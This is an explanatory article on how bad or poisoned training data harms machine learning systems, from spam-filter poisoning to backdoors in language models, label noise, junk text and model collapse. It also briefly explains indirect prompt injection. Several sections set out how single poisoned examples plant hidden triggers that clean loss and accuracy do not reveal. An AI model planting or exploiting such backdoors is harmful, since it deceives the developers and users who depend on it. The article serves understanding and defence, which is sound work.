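# Garbage in, garbage out: security risks of training machine learning systems on data from unreliable sources

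## What does "garbage in, garbage out" mean for a system that learns from data?

"Garbage in, garbage out", or GIGO, is the principle that a computer working from faulty input will produce faulty output. Computer operators used the phrase about mispunched cards and mistyped tax records long before machine learning became common. A machine learning system takes its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so whoever supplies the examples can influence what the system does. Training data may be faulty by accident, or someone may have made it faulty on purpose to change the system, a practice security researchers call data poisoning.

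### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is older than the electronic computer. Two members of Parliament, one from each House, each asked the English mathematician Charles Babbage whether the mechanical calculator he had designed would give the right answers if he put in the wrong figures. Babbage recalled their questions in *Difference Engine No. I*, a chapter of his 1864 memoirs, and wrote that he could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question".

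The earliest known printing of the phrase is in the Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* reproduces the article, which profiles the US Army's computer staff and quotes one of them, William Mellin: "If the programmer made mistakes the machine will make mistakes." Mellin was talking about careless programming, not bad data. By October 1961, a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase in today's sense, about a machine whose reliability depended on the information its operators fed it.

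Nobody knows who coined the phrase, and two popular attributions are doubtful. The first is to a syndicated report of 1 April 1963 on the computers of the US tax service, which World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* gives as its first example. The report was long thought to be the phrase's first appearance in print, although it already called the phrase "an adage of computer men". The 1957 article is earlier, as Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* pointed out, and so is a 1959 business journal that Shapiro (2006) had already reported in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*. The second attribution is to George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, who wrote in a 2004 blog comment that he believed he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, and then asked, "Did I?" According to Atlas Obscura, an anonymous Wikipedia editor stated this belief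 as fact in 2007, a printed book made the same claim three years later, and in 2011 the book was added to the Wikipedia article as a citation for the claim. Mellin was using the phrase before Fuechsel's courses began, and did not claim to have invented it either.

A 1969 congressional report, quoted by the National Library of Medicine, warned lay readers of a further hazard, believing in "Garbage in, gospel out".

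### Bad input and bad rules

In an ordinary program, the rules are separate from the data. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by an hourly rate. If a clerk types 400 hours instead of 40, one employee's pay is wrong, but the other employees' pay is unaffected, and correcting the entry fixes the error. A learning system computes its rules from the data during training, so a bad example changes the rules, which then apply even to later inputs that have nothing wrong with them. Mellin's 1957 explanation therefore suits machine learning fairly well, because bad training data has an effect like that of bad programming.

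Babbage's chapter contains a closer parallel to training than the famous question. It describes a clerk drawing up a table of meat prices at five pence a pound. If the clerk multiplies each weight by five, a mistake affects only one line, but if he adds five to the line above, one mistake makes every later line wrong. Training resembles the running addition because an early mistake stays in the result. Babbage could check the whole column by computing the last line directly and comparing it with the running total. Checking one answer can't verify a trained model in the same way. A good score on test questions shows that the model is right on most inputs of the kind tested, but the model may still fail on a few inputs that somebody picked.

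### How a system learns from examples

Suppose a company runs a spam filter for all its staff. Staff press "spam" or "not spam" on the messages they receive, and the filter retrains on their reports once a week. Each reported message is a training example, and the button press is its label, the answer the filter should learn to give.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied a real filter of this type, SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes learns by counting. For every word, let s be the share of spam messages that contain it and h the share of legitimate messages that do. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the word's score is

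score = s / (s + h)

and a score near 1 points to spam. For a new message SpamBayes combines the scores of the most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. By default it passes the message as legitimate up to 0.15, marks it as spam above 0.9, and marks it "unsure" in between.

A spam filter can learn a bad rule from bad examples. For instance, a supplier's name might appear in 2 of 5,000 spam messages and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a spam score of about 0.09. If somebody then sends 100 spam messages that mention the supplier, users correctly report them as spam, and the filter retrains, the score rises to 0.83. The name now makes genuine mail from the supplier look suspicious, although the supplier has changed nothing.

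Neural networks, the kind of system behind chatbots, do not count words. They hold their rules in parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training runs an example through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. If a filter gives a message a 90% probability of being spam and the label reads "spam", a common loss function gives −ln(0.9), about 0.1. If the label reads "not spam", the loss is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Calculus then yields the gradient, which states for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

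new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Training repeats this many times, usually on small batches of examples. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, whether or not the label is correct, so a wrong label produces a gradient step just as a right one does.

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which is more text than any staff of human readers could check.

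Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a product. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, to imitate ideal responses written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People also compared pairs of responses, and a second model learned from those comparisons to predict which response a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards responses that the second model scored highly. Post-training data is far smaller and of higher quality than web text, but it also comes from many people, including contractors and users, so a bad source can enter at this stage as well as in pretraining.

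### Four kinds of bad data

The company's filter can suffer from all four. Random error has no pattern. One user accidentally marks an advertisement "not spam", and another accidentally marks a colleague's note "spam". Systematic error leans in one direction. If many users press "spam" to get rid of newsletters they once signed up for, the filter learns that newsletters are spam, and collecting more reports from the same users only reinforces the error. Junk is material with nothing useful in it, such as messages of garbled characters.

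Poison is data that somebody inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes advanced spammer groups that reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the Gmail filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein does not give a figure for how far any of them moved the filter.

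Poisoned data differs from other bad data because someone corrupted it on purpose, but a single record doesn't reveal that intent. A spam message labeled "not spam" looks the same whether a tired employee or a spammer mislabeled it. The difference lies in which examples are bad, since an attacker, unlike someone making mistakes, can place every bad example where it does the most damage. Research has largely treated deliberate and accidental problems separately. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary from their taxonomy.

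### Bad training data and bad input at the time of use

Many attacks on a spam filter do not interfere with its training. A spammer can reword a message until the existing filter lets it through, which leaves the filter's rules unchanged. Bursztein describes a spammer who padded messages with reputable web domains in a part that Gmail did not display. Nelson and colleagues distinguished their own attacks, which modified the filter, from earlier ones that modified the spam.

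With chatbots, the line between training data and input is easier to miss because the same web page can serve as either. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when a user asks a question, they search the web or a document store and place what they find in the model's context, the text it uses to compose its answer. An attacker who controls one of those pages can plant instructions in it, and the model may follow them because it receives instructions and data through a single channel. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, does not change the model's parameters. The page stops influencing the model once it is gone from the context and from any notes the system has saved. If the page had been in the pretraining data, deleting it from the web after training would not change the model.

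The two routes overlap when a system trains on inputs it has already received. The company's filter, for example, sorts a message on Monday and trains on it at the weekend. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, including Gmail's, all involved systems that kept learning from outside data after release.

### Who is attacking, and what they want

The danger of poisoning depends on what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. Security researchers describe these in a threat model.

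Nelson and colleagues assumed an outsider who can send mail that the filter will later train on. The attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and every attack message enters the training data labelled as spam, which is correct. Poisoning with examples whose labels look right to a human checker is called a clean-label attack, and reviewing the labels will not expose it. The Gmail spammers, by contrast, could control labels by pressing the buttons. Limiting how much any one user's reports count would hinder them but do little against an outsider who only sends mail.

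Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows almost nothing. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how much damage an attack could do at worst. A spammer who knows only that the staff write in English is much closer to the black-box case.

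An attacker can have one of three goals. An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues simulated one with spam that contained many words from ordinary correspondence, so that retraining the filter raised the spam scores of those words. The filter then marked legitimate mail as spam or "unsure" so often that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

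A targeted attack aims to change the output for particular inputs or subjects. The same paper gives the example of a contractor who wants the filter to keep a rival's bid out of the customer's inbox. The team targeted 20 legitimate messages and used 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in a target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

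A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an image patch. A backdoored spam filter would treat ordinary mail correctly but let through any message containing the attacker's trigger. In the first published demonstration, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. The attacker must be able to alter the training data to plant the association and then add the trigger to an input.

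Indiscriminate attacks are easier for a defender to notice than targeted ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, indiscriminate attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures, while targeted ones are "notoriously challenging to defend against". They call indiscriminate attacks "availability poisoning", but Nelson and colleagues use "availability" for any attack that blocks legitimate mail, including the one on the rival's bid.

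### Poison rate and poison count

The poison rate is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The indiscriminate attack on SpamBayes added 101 poisoned messages to 10,000 others, a poison rate of 1%.

The poison rate depends on whether it is measured in messages or tokens, because the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues note that in one version of the attack, 204 messages, or 2% of the total, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. The poison rate by tokens was therefore about 86%. The 1% figure is correct, but it makes the filter sound more fragile than it was.

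The difference between rate and count matters most when datasets grow. If an attack's success depends on the rate, an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as much poison. If it depends on the count, a larger dataset offers no extra protection. The rate matters for SpamBayes because s and h in its formula are both shares. With a hundred times as much honest mail, the 100 messages that lifted the supplier's score from 0.09 to 0.83 would lift it only to 0.13. Large language models may behave differently. Researchers at Anthropic and partner institutes found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes.

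## How does a bad training example change the finished model?

Each training example pulls on the model's parameters, and this pull is the negative of the example's gradient. Each gradient step follows the sum of the pulls, and training settles where they cancel. A bad example changes the finished model by shifting the point where the pulls cancel, and the size and direction of its own pull determine how far. The number of bad examples is only a rough guide to the damage, because one of them can pull harder than a hundred others.

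### One bad point on a straight line

The simplest case is a straight line through the origin, which has a single parameter, the slope w. For an input x, the line predicts wx. Under the usual squared loss, ½(wx − y)², a training point (x, y) pulls on the slope with strength

pull = (y − wx) × x

The part in brackets is how far the line is from the point. Multiplying this by x gives a point far from the origin more influence on the line.

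The three honest points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all lie on a line of slope 1, so at that slope every pull is zero. Adding the bad point (2, −16) introduces a pull of −36. Nothing opposes it, so the slope starts to fall. As it falls, the honest points begin to pull upwards, and the bad point's pull weakens because the line is getting closer to it. The fitted line ends up with a slope of −1, even though three of the four points lie on a rising line. At that slope, the honest points' pulls of 2, 8 and 18 balance the bad point's pull of −28.

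The bad point has this much effect because −16 is much further from zero than any honest value. Suppose the people running the training reject every number greater than 3 or less than −3. The most damaging point that still gets through is (3, −3), and adding it to the three honest points gives a slope of 5/23, about 0.22. The line now rises, as it should, but one bad point in four has still removed more than three-quarters of its slope. A range check limits the harm a bad example can do, but that harm can still be large.

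Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that without any such limit, for any set of honest data and any target model, some single extra point makes the target the best fit. The result covers linear regression with any number of parameters, and also logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no questions. The extra point's pull at the target model is equal and opposite to the sum of the honest points' pulls there. Such a point always exists, because an unrestricted point can pull with any strength in any direction. The total pull is then zero, and since the loss in these problems has only one valley, the target lies at the bottom of it. Adding a million more honest points would not prevent this, but would only change the pull that the extra point has to supply.

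Hoang notes that the construction doesn't work when inputs are bounded, as image pixels usually are, from 0 to 255. An attacker's influence also depends on which part of the example they control. In a linear model with many inputs, an example's input sets the line along which it pulls the model's parameters, while its label sets only how strongly it pulls and which way along that line. An attacker who also writes the inputs can therefore make every poisoned example pull the same way, while one who can only mislabel existing examples is limited to the lines those examples set. In Hoang's analysis, the advantage of controlling the inputs grows with the number of parameters.

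### When only a small fraction is bad

One bad point in four is an extreme case. For a training set that is mostly honest, there is a general approximation. Let ε be the fraction of the training data that is bad, whether by accident or on purpose. Training settles where

(1 − ε) × average honest gradient + ε × average bad gradient = 0

Write θ₀ for the parameters that the model would have reached on honest data alone. At θ₀ the average honest gradient is zero. A small step δ away from θ₀ raises it to about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the honest training loss. H describes the shape of the valley around θ₀: how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. Write g for the average gradient of the bad examples at θ₀. For small ε the balance becomes Hδ + εg = 0, so

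change in parameters ≈ −εH⁻¹g

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Multiplying by the inverse amounts to dividing by the curvature. The same bad gradient therefore moves the parameters a long way in directions where the honest loss is nearly flat, and only slightly where it is steep.

The clean loss, meaning the average loss on fresh honest data, then rises by about

(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

Here G is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, and gᵀ is g written as a row, so the whole product is a single number. The formula contains ε² but no term in ε alone because θ₀ minimizes the clean loss, so the slope there is zero. If 1% of the data is bad, the parameters move by an amount proportional to 0.01, but the clean loss rises in proportion to 0.0001. A small amount of contamination therefore shifts the model but does little harm on average.

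The formula closely predicts the straight-line fit. With 99 honest points spread evenly over the same three positions and one copy of (3, −3), it predicts a slope of 0.961, and the exact fit is 0.962. The clean loss rises by about 0.0035. With one bad point in 1,000, it rises by about 0.000035, so cutting the share of bad data tenfold makes the increase a hundred times smaller.

The approximation depends on several conditions, not all of which hold when training large language models. The fraction of bad points must be small. With one bad point in four, the formula gives a slope of 0.04, but the true slope is 0.22. The valley must curve upwards in every direction, since otherwise H has no inverse. Training must reach the bottom of the valley, and the bottom for the training data must also be the bottom for fresh data.

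### Damage to language models

In 2026 a research team trained language models from scratch to measure how poisoned training data affects their loss on clean text. The models followed the design of OLMo, a family of openly published language models, and had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each poisoned model, the team also trained a clean model with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. It then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

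The poisoned data consisted of chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a trigger. The reply was random gibberish in one version and a French translation of English text in the other. The team set the poisoning rate as a share of tokens, so the length of the poisoned exchanges did not distort it.

Under the small-ε formula, the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, should grow as ε². The measurements instead fitted

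Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

with a constant C and an exponent a that was not a whole number. The exponent also drifted during training. In the smaller models it started at about 1 and fell towards 0, while in the larger ones it started near 1 and then rose. The difference between 1 and 2 matters to anyone trying to clean a dataset. Removing nine-tenths of the poison divides the damage by 100 if the exponent is 2, but only by 10 if it is 1.

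An exponent of 1 arises because training data is finite, so the parameters θ₀ that minimize the training loss don't quite minimize the loss on fresh text. The loss on fresh text therefore slopes slightly at θ₀, and a small step up that slope raises that loss in proportion to ε. The mismatch between the two minima was larger in the smaller models.

The team proved that a fractional exponent cannot arise when the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a properly curved minimum. It attributes such exponents to flat directions. When it measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters, it found a heavy tail, meaning that extremely flat directions were far from rare. The tail's fitted exponent, about 0.33, implies that among directions with curvature below some low threshold, roughly a tenth have curvature below one-thousandth of that threshold.

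Gradient descent learns the steep directions first and reaches the flat ones later. Longer training therefore has two opposite effects. It improves the fit to honest data, and it gives the poison time to move parameters that honest data barely holds in place. In the team's account the unlearnt part of the honest task shrinks with training time T as T to the power −β, while the displacement due to poison grows as T to the power γ. When the two effects are about equal in size, the extra loss grows as ε to the power

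a = 2β / (β + γ)

The exponent approaches 2 only when β is very large, which means the heavy tail is gone. With the measured value of 0.33 and the team's neutral choices for the remaining quantities, the formula gives an exponent of about 1.14.

The exact mathematics applies to a simplified regression problem. The team calls the extension to language models a modelling hypothesis, and it depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested, including that real training runs last about as long as the two effects take to balance. The departure from ε² is therefore better established than the reason for it, though the evidence for the departure comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

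The regression problem also gives a reason not to extend the fitted curve to very low poison rates. Honest examples dilute the poison when every parameter has plenty of them, but a single poisoned example can outweigh them if it reaches a parameter that has only a handful. Lowering the poison rate then makes this happen less often, but doesn't reduce the damage each time it does. In one set of simulations, the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as honest data per parameter became scarce. With an exponent of 0.5, removing 99% of the poison removes only 90% of the damage.

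### Why average loss can miss a backdoor

The losses above are averages over clean inputs, but a backdoor acts on inputs that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test set has no such inputs. Even if one test input in a million contained the trigger, and the model got all of those inputs wrong, measured accuracy would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points.

A poisoned example can plant a backdoor without changing the model's ordinary behaviour, so clean loss may not reveal it. Suppose the straight-line model has a second input, z, so that it predicts wx + vz, and z is 0 in every honest example. In the company's spam filter, z might mark an invented word that no real message contains. The honest examples have no effect on v. If the training data also includes one poisoned example with x = 0, z = 1 and y = −10, only that example affects v, so training sets v to −10 and leaves w at 1. Ordinary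 predictions stay the same, but the prediction for any input with z = 1 is 10 lower than it would be with z = 0. The result is the same however many honest examples there are.

The small-ε formula does not apply to this case. The honest loss is completely flat in the direction of v, so H has no inverse, and the size of the change no longer depends on ε.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model without changing any clean predictions, provided it is placed in a direction that clean data never uses. The attacker does not need to see any honest examples and can rely on rough facts such as the size of the training set, the largest allowed input and the training method. If honest data extends slightly in the chosen direction, the guarantee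 requires a stronger poisoned example, and the required strength grows with the size of the dataset. In tests on standard datasets that included emails and small photographs, single poisoned examples reached attack success rates of 100% on test inputs with the trigger added, and the team saw no loss of clean performance. They did not examine whether a filter would catch the poisoned example, which is a serious gap because making one example very strong may also make it conspicuous.

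Most triggers overlap somewhat with ordinary data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved such a case exactly. Their data forms two overlapping clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a small fraction of one class, shifts those examples by a fixed amount (the trigger), and relabels them as the other class. To first order in the poisoned fraction, clean accuracy does not change, because the poison moves the boundary towards one class and the extra mistakes on that class cancel the mistakes avoided on the other. But the attack success rate, here the share of triggered inputs from the first class that the model puts in the second, rises in proportion to the poisoned fraction.

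A numerical example in the linear version of their model shows the size of that difference. Suppose the classes lie far enough apart for a clean accuracy of 97.7%. If the attacker poisons 1% of one class with a trigger about 14 times the size of the random noise in the data, the attack success rate rises from 2.3% to about 60%. Clean accuracy drops by less than 0.2 percentage points, which most developers would attribute to chance.

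An attacker with fewer poisoned examples can compensate with a stronger trigger. In the linear model, an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. Seddik and Seddik found that if the model also learns its own features from the data, as neural networks do, a trigger about three times as strong is enough, because training on the poisoned examples teaches the model to detect the trigger. They proved this for a single artificial neuron. In experiments on three datasets of small images, attacks on networks that learned features also needed a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with frozen features, at every poisoned fraction tested.

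Training loss is no more reliable as a warning sign. In *SilentCall* (2026), which included 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter language model, the loss did not show whether the model had learned a backdoor. Clean data even helped hide the backdoor by keeping the model's behaviour steady when the trigger was absent. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

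### Memorising rare examples

Real networks rarely have an unused input like z, but they do have enough spare capacity to memorise individual examples. If an example has an odd label, training keeps adjusting the model until it assigns that label. In a large network, this can often be done with a change that hardly affects the model's other answers. The example then has less effect on further training, and nothing in the training process favours undoing the change.

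In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on images with randomly assigned labels. The networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new images, because there was no rule to learn. Feldman later argued that memorising is also useful. Real data has a long tail of unusual cases, many of which appear only once or twice in a training set, and a model that treats them as noise will get similar cases wrong. A developer who suppresses memorising to stop a model learning poisoned examples therefore risks losing accuracy on legitimate rare cases.

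Whether a few bad labels matter depends on how similar inputs are labelled. Suppose a training set has 10,000 ordinary photographs of cats, 100 of which are mislabelled "dog". If the network cannot distinguish those 100 from the rest, the logarithmic loss from the spam example is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions of the labels. It will give "dog" a probability of 1% and still answer "cat". Now suppose the 100 mislabelled photographs all have the same small patch in one corner, and no other photograph has it. Every photograph with the patch is then labelled "dog". The training set still has only 100 bad labels, but the 9,900 correctly labelled photographs do little to stop the network from associating the patch with "dog", because none of them has the patch.

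*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this spare room as a model family's memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary task, that it can memorise on top of a correct classifier. If that capacity is zero for the inputs an attacker can produce with a trigger, no backdoor attack of the kind the paper defines can succeed. If it is above zero, some attack exists, and a capacity of k leaves room for k different backdoors at once. The theorem does not make an attack easy to find or give the amount of poisoned data a particular network would need.

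## When does accidentally bad data harm a model, and when does it wash out?

Accidentally bad data often does little harm. When labels are wrong at random, a model still learns the right rule from a large enough training set. Errors that share a cause are more dangerous, because collecting more data from the same source brings in more of the same errors.

### Random label errors

Suppose each member of the company's staff presses the wrong button with probability η (the Greek letter eta), whatever the message. The supplier's name from the earlier example began with a score of 0.09, from 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. If η is 0.2, staff will on average report 5.6 of those 22 messages as spam and 16.4 as legitimate, and the score becomes 5.6/22, about 0.25. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the general rule is

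noisy score = η + (1 − 2η) × true score

Random errors therefore move every score towards 0.5, which makes the filter less certain. But while η is below one half, on average no score crosses 0.5, so a word that indicated legitimate mail still does.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version for a learner that picks from a finite list of yes-or-no rules. Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Adding the two gives

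disagreement rate = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at rate η, and every other rule disagrees more often. With enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is the correct one or close to it.

Label noise at rate η increases the number of examples needed to find the correct rule. It narrows the gap in error rate between the correct rule and a bad one from d to d(1 − 2η), and the number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap. The data requirement therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², which means 2.8 times as much data as with clean labels at η = 0.2 and 25 times as much at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels contain no information, so no amount of data helps.

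The proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Angluin and Laird show how it fails otherwise. For example, a dataset might contain two types of input that should both get the answer "yes". The common type makes up 90% of the data and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The rare type makes up the other 10% and has a wrong label 60% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, which is less than half. But a rule that answers "no" only for the rare type disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so it fits the data better than the correct rule, and more data makes this result more certain.

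Neural networks can memorise wrong labels, so they might have tolerated noise less well than Angluin and Laird's learner. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits in a clean test set. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 89% of the training labels were wrong. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that when errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes, certain deep networks can approach the best achievable accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, that limit is 90%, just above the share of wrong labels in the 2017 experiment.

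The digit experiments also roughly match the inverse-square rule. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The training set therefore grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. The correct label's lead over chance shrank from 1/11 to 1/51, which under the rule should require 21.5 times as many examples.

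Harder tasks tolerated less dilution. A network reached 85% accuracy on small photographs of ten kinds of object with 10 random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time with 5 random labels per correct one. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, and accuracy held up as long as the correct label stayed at least slightly more common than any wrong one. In all these experiments, though, the chance of an error depended only on the class of the image, whereas human labellers tend to get particular kinds of image wrong.

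### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that 200 of the filter's 10,000 training messages are legitimate mail from a Portuguese office, and that staff who can't read them report all 200 as spam. Every other label is right, so the error rate is 2%. Random errors at that rate would move the supplier's score only from 0.09 to 0.11. With these errors, the filter learns that Portuguese words indicate spam and blocks all the office's mail, while still sorting 98% of mail correctly. If the company tests the filter on reports it held back from the same staff, it may measure 100% accuracy, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

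Standard research datasets contain similarly skewed errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the test labels of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Software flagged labels that disagreed with a model's confident predictions, and five human workers reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The workers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches in QuickDraw. It was 2.9% for IMDB film reviews, 3.9% for Amazon product reviews and 5.83% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds, since nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

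The human checks indicated that most of the errors were systematic. A labeller is more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, large networks predicted the wrong label more often than small networks did, and the corrected label less often. The networks had trained on separate images, so this suggests that the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake.

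Larger networks withstood random noise better in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, but they reproduced systematic errors more faithfully in Northcutt and colleagues' audit. The practical effect on ImageNet was small, because correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking. But if the prevalence of mislabelled test images had been 6% higher, an 18-layer network would have beaten its 50-layer counterpart on the corrected labels while still losing to it on the original ones.

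### Junk text

Pretraining text has no human labels to get wrong, but a language model learns to reproduce the style of its training text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether low-quality social media posts would damage models that had already finished training. They continued pretraining four open models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on posts from Twitter/X, then repeated a short round of instruction training.

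The team defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, another language model separated sensational or superficial posts from better ones, and its labels matched those of human graders 76% of the time. The junk and control training sets each contained about 1.22 million tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on school science questions when prompted to reason step by step. Without training on any of the extra posts, the model scored 77.2%.

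| Junk as a share of the posts | Engagement definition | Quality definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Short, popular posts did more damage as their share rose, although a 20% share lowered performance by less than one point. Sensational posts did visible damage only when they made up the whole training set, and replacing one-fifth of them with better posts was enough to prevent it.

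The effect varied a great deal between models. Going from no junk to all junk under the engagement definition lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the science questions by 14.9 points, while the score of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, fell by only 4.5. Across the four models, Xing and colleagues report a Hedges' g above 0.3 for reasoning and for tasks with long inputs. Hedges' g is the difference between the junk and control averages divided by the spread between models, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An average over four such different models is imprecise. The control posts also changed the models. They lowered Llama's science score by 5 points under the engagement definition and made it more likely to follow harmful instructions under both definitions.

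In 84% of its failures, the junk-trained Llama model gave no reasoning before its answer, as one would expect after training on very short posts. But length was only part of the cause. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points when selecting by length alone. Nobody has explained why popularity matters so much. The damage was also hard to reverse, and after further instruction training on 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original.

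The 1.22 million tokens are less than a ten-millionth of the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3. They had a large effect because they came at the end of training and, in the worst case, with nothing else mixed in. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of updating a finished model on a narrow stream of posts, but weak evidence about the effect of the same posts scattered through a pretraining set.

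### Training on the output of other models

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detection software's errors. Since January 2025 the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer's choice of sites affects how much of this text enters a training set. The estimate counts pages rather than tokens, and model-written text isn't necessarily bad.

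Models trained on other models' output may get steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. Later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse when they trained on none of the original text, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

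Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a dataset, and each model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training data, then generates 1,000 words to train the next model. The chance that the first model's output omits the word is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a loop of this kind, every outcome but one eventually disappears.

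Real training sets, however, usually grow, and old text stays in them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. In a linear model, every generation's batch of data introduces some random error. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up in full, and after n generations the squared error is n times that of the first model. If the batches accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data, so it shifts the fit by about 1/i as much and adds about 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then at most

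1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After ten generations, replacement gives 10 and accumulation at most 1.55.

A larger dataset alone does not achieve this. If each generation discards all earlier data but produces a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i². Their sum is 2.9 after ten generations and grows without limit.

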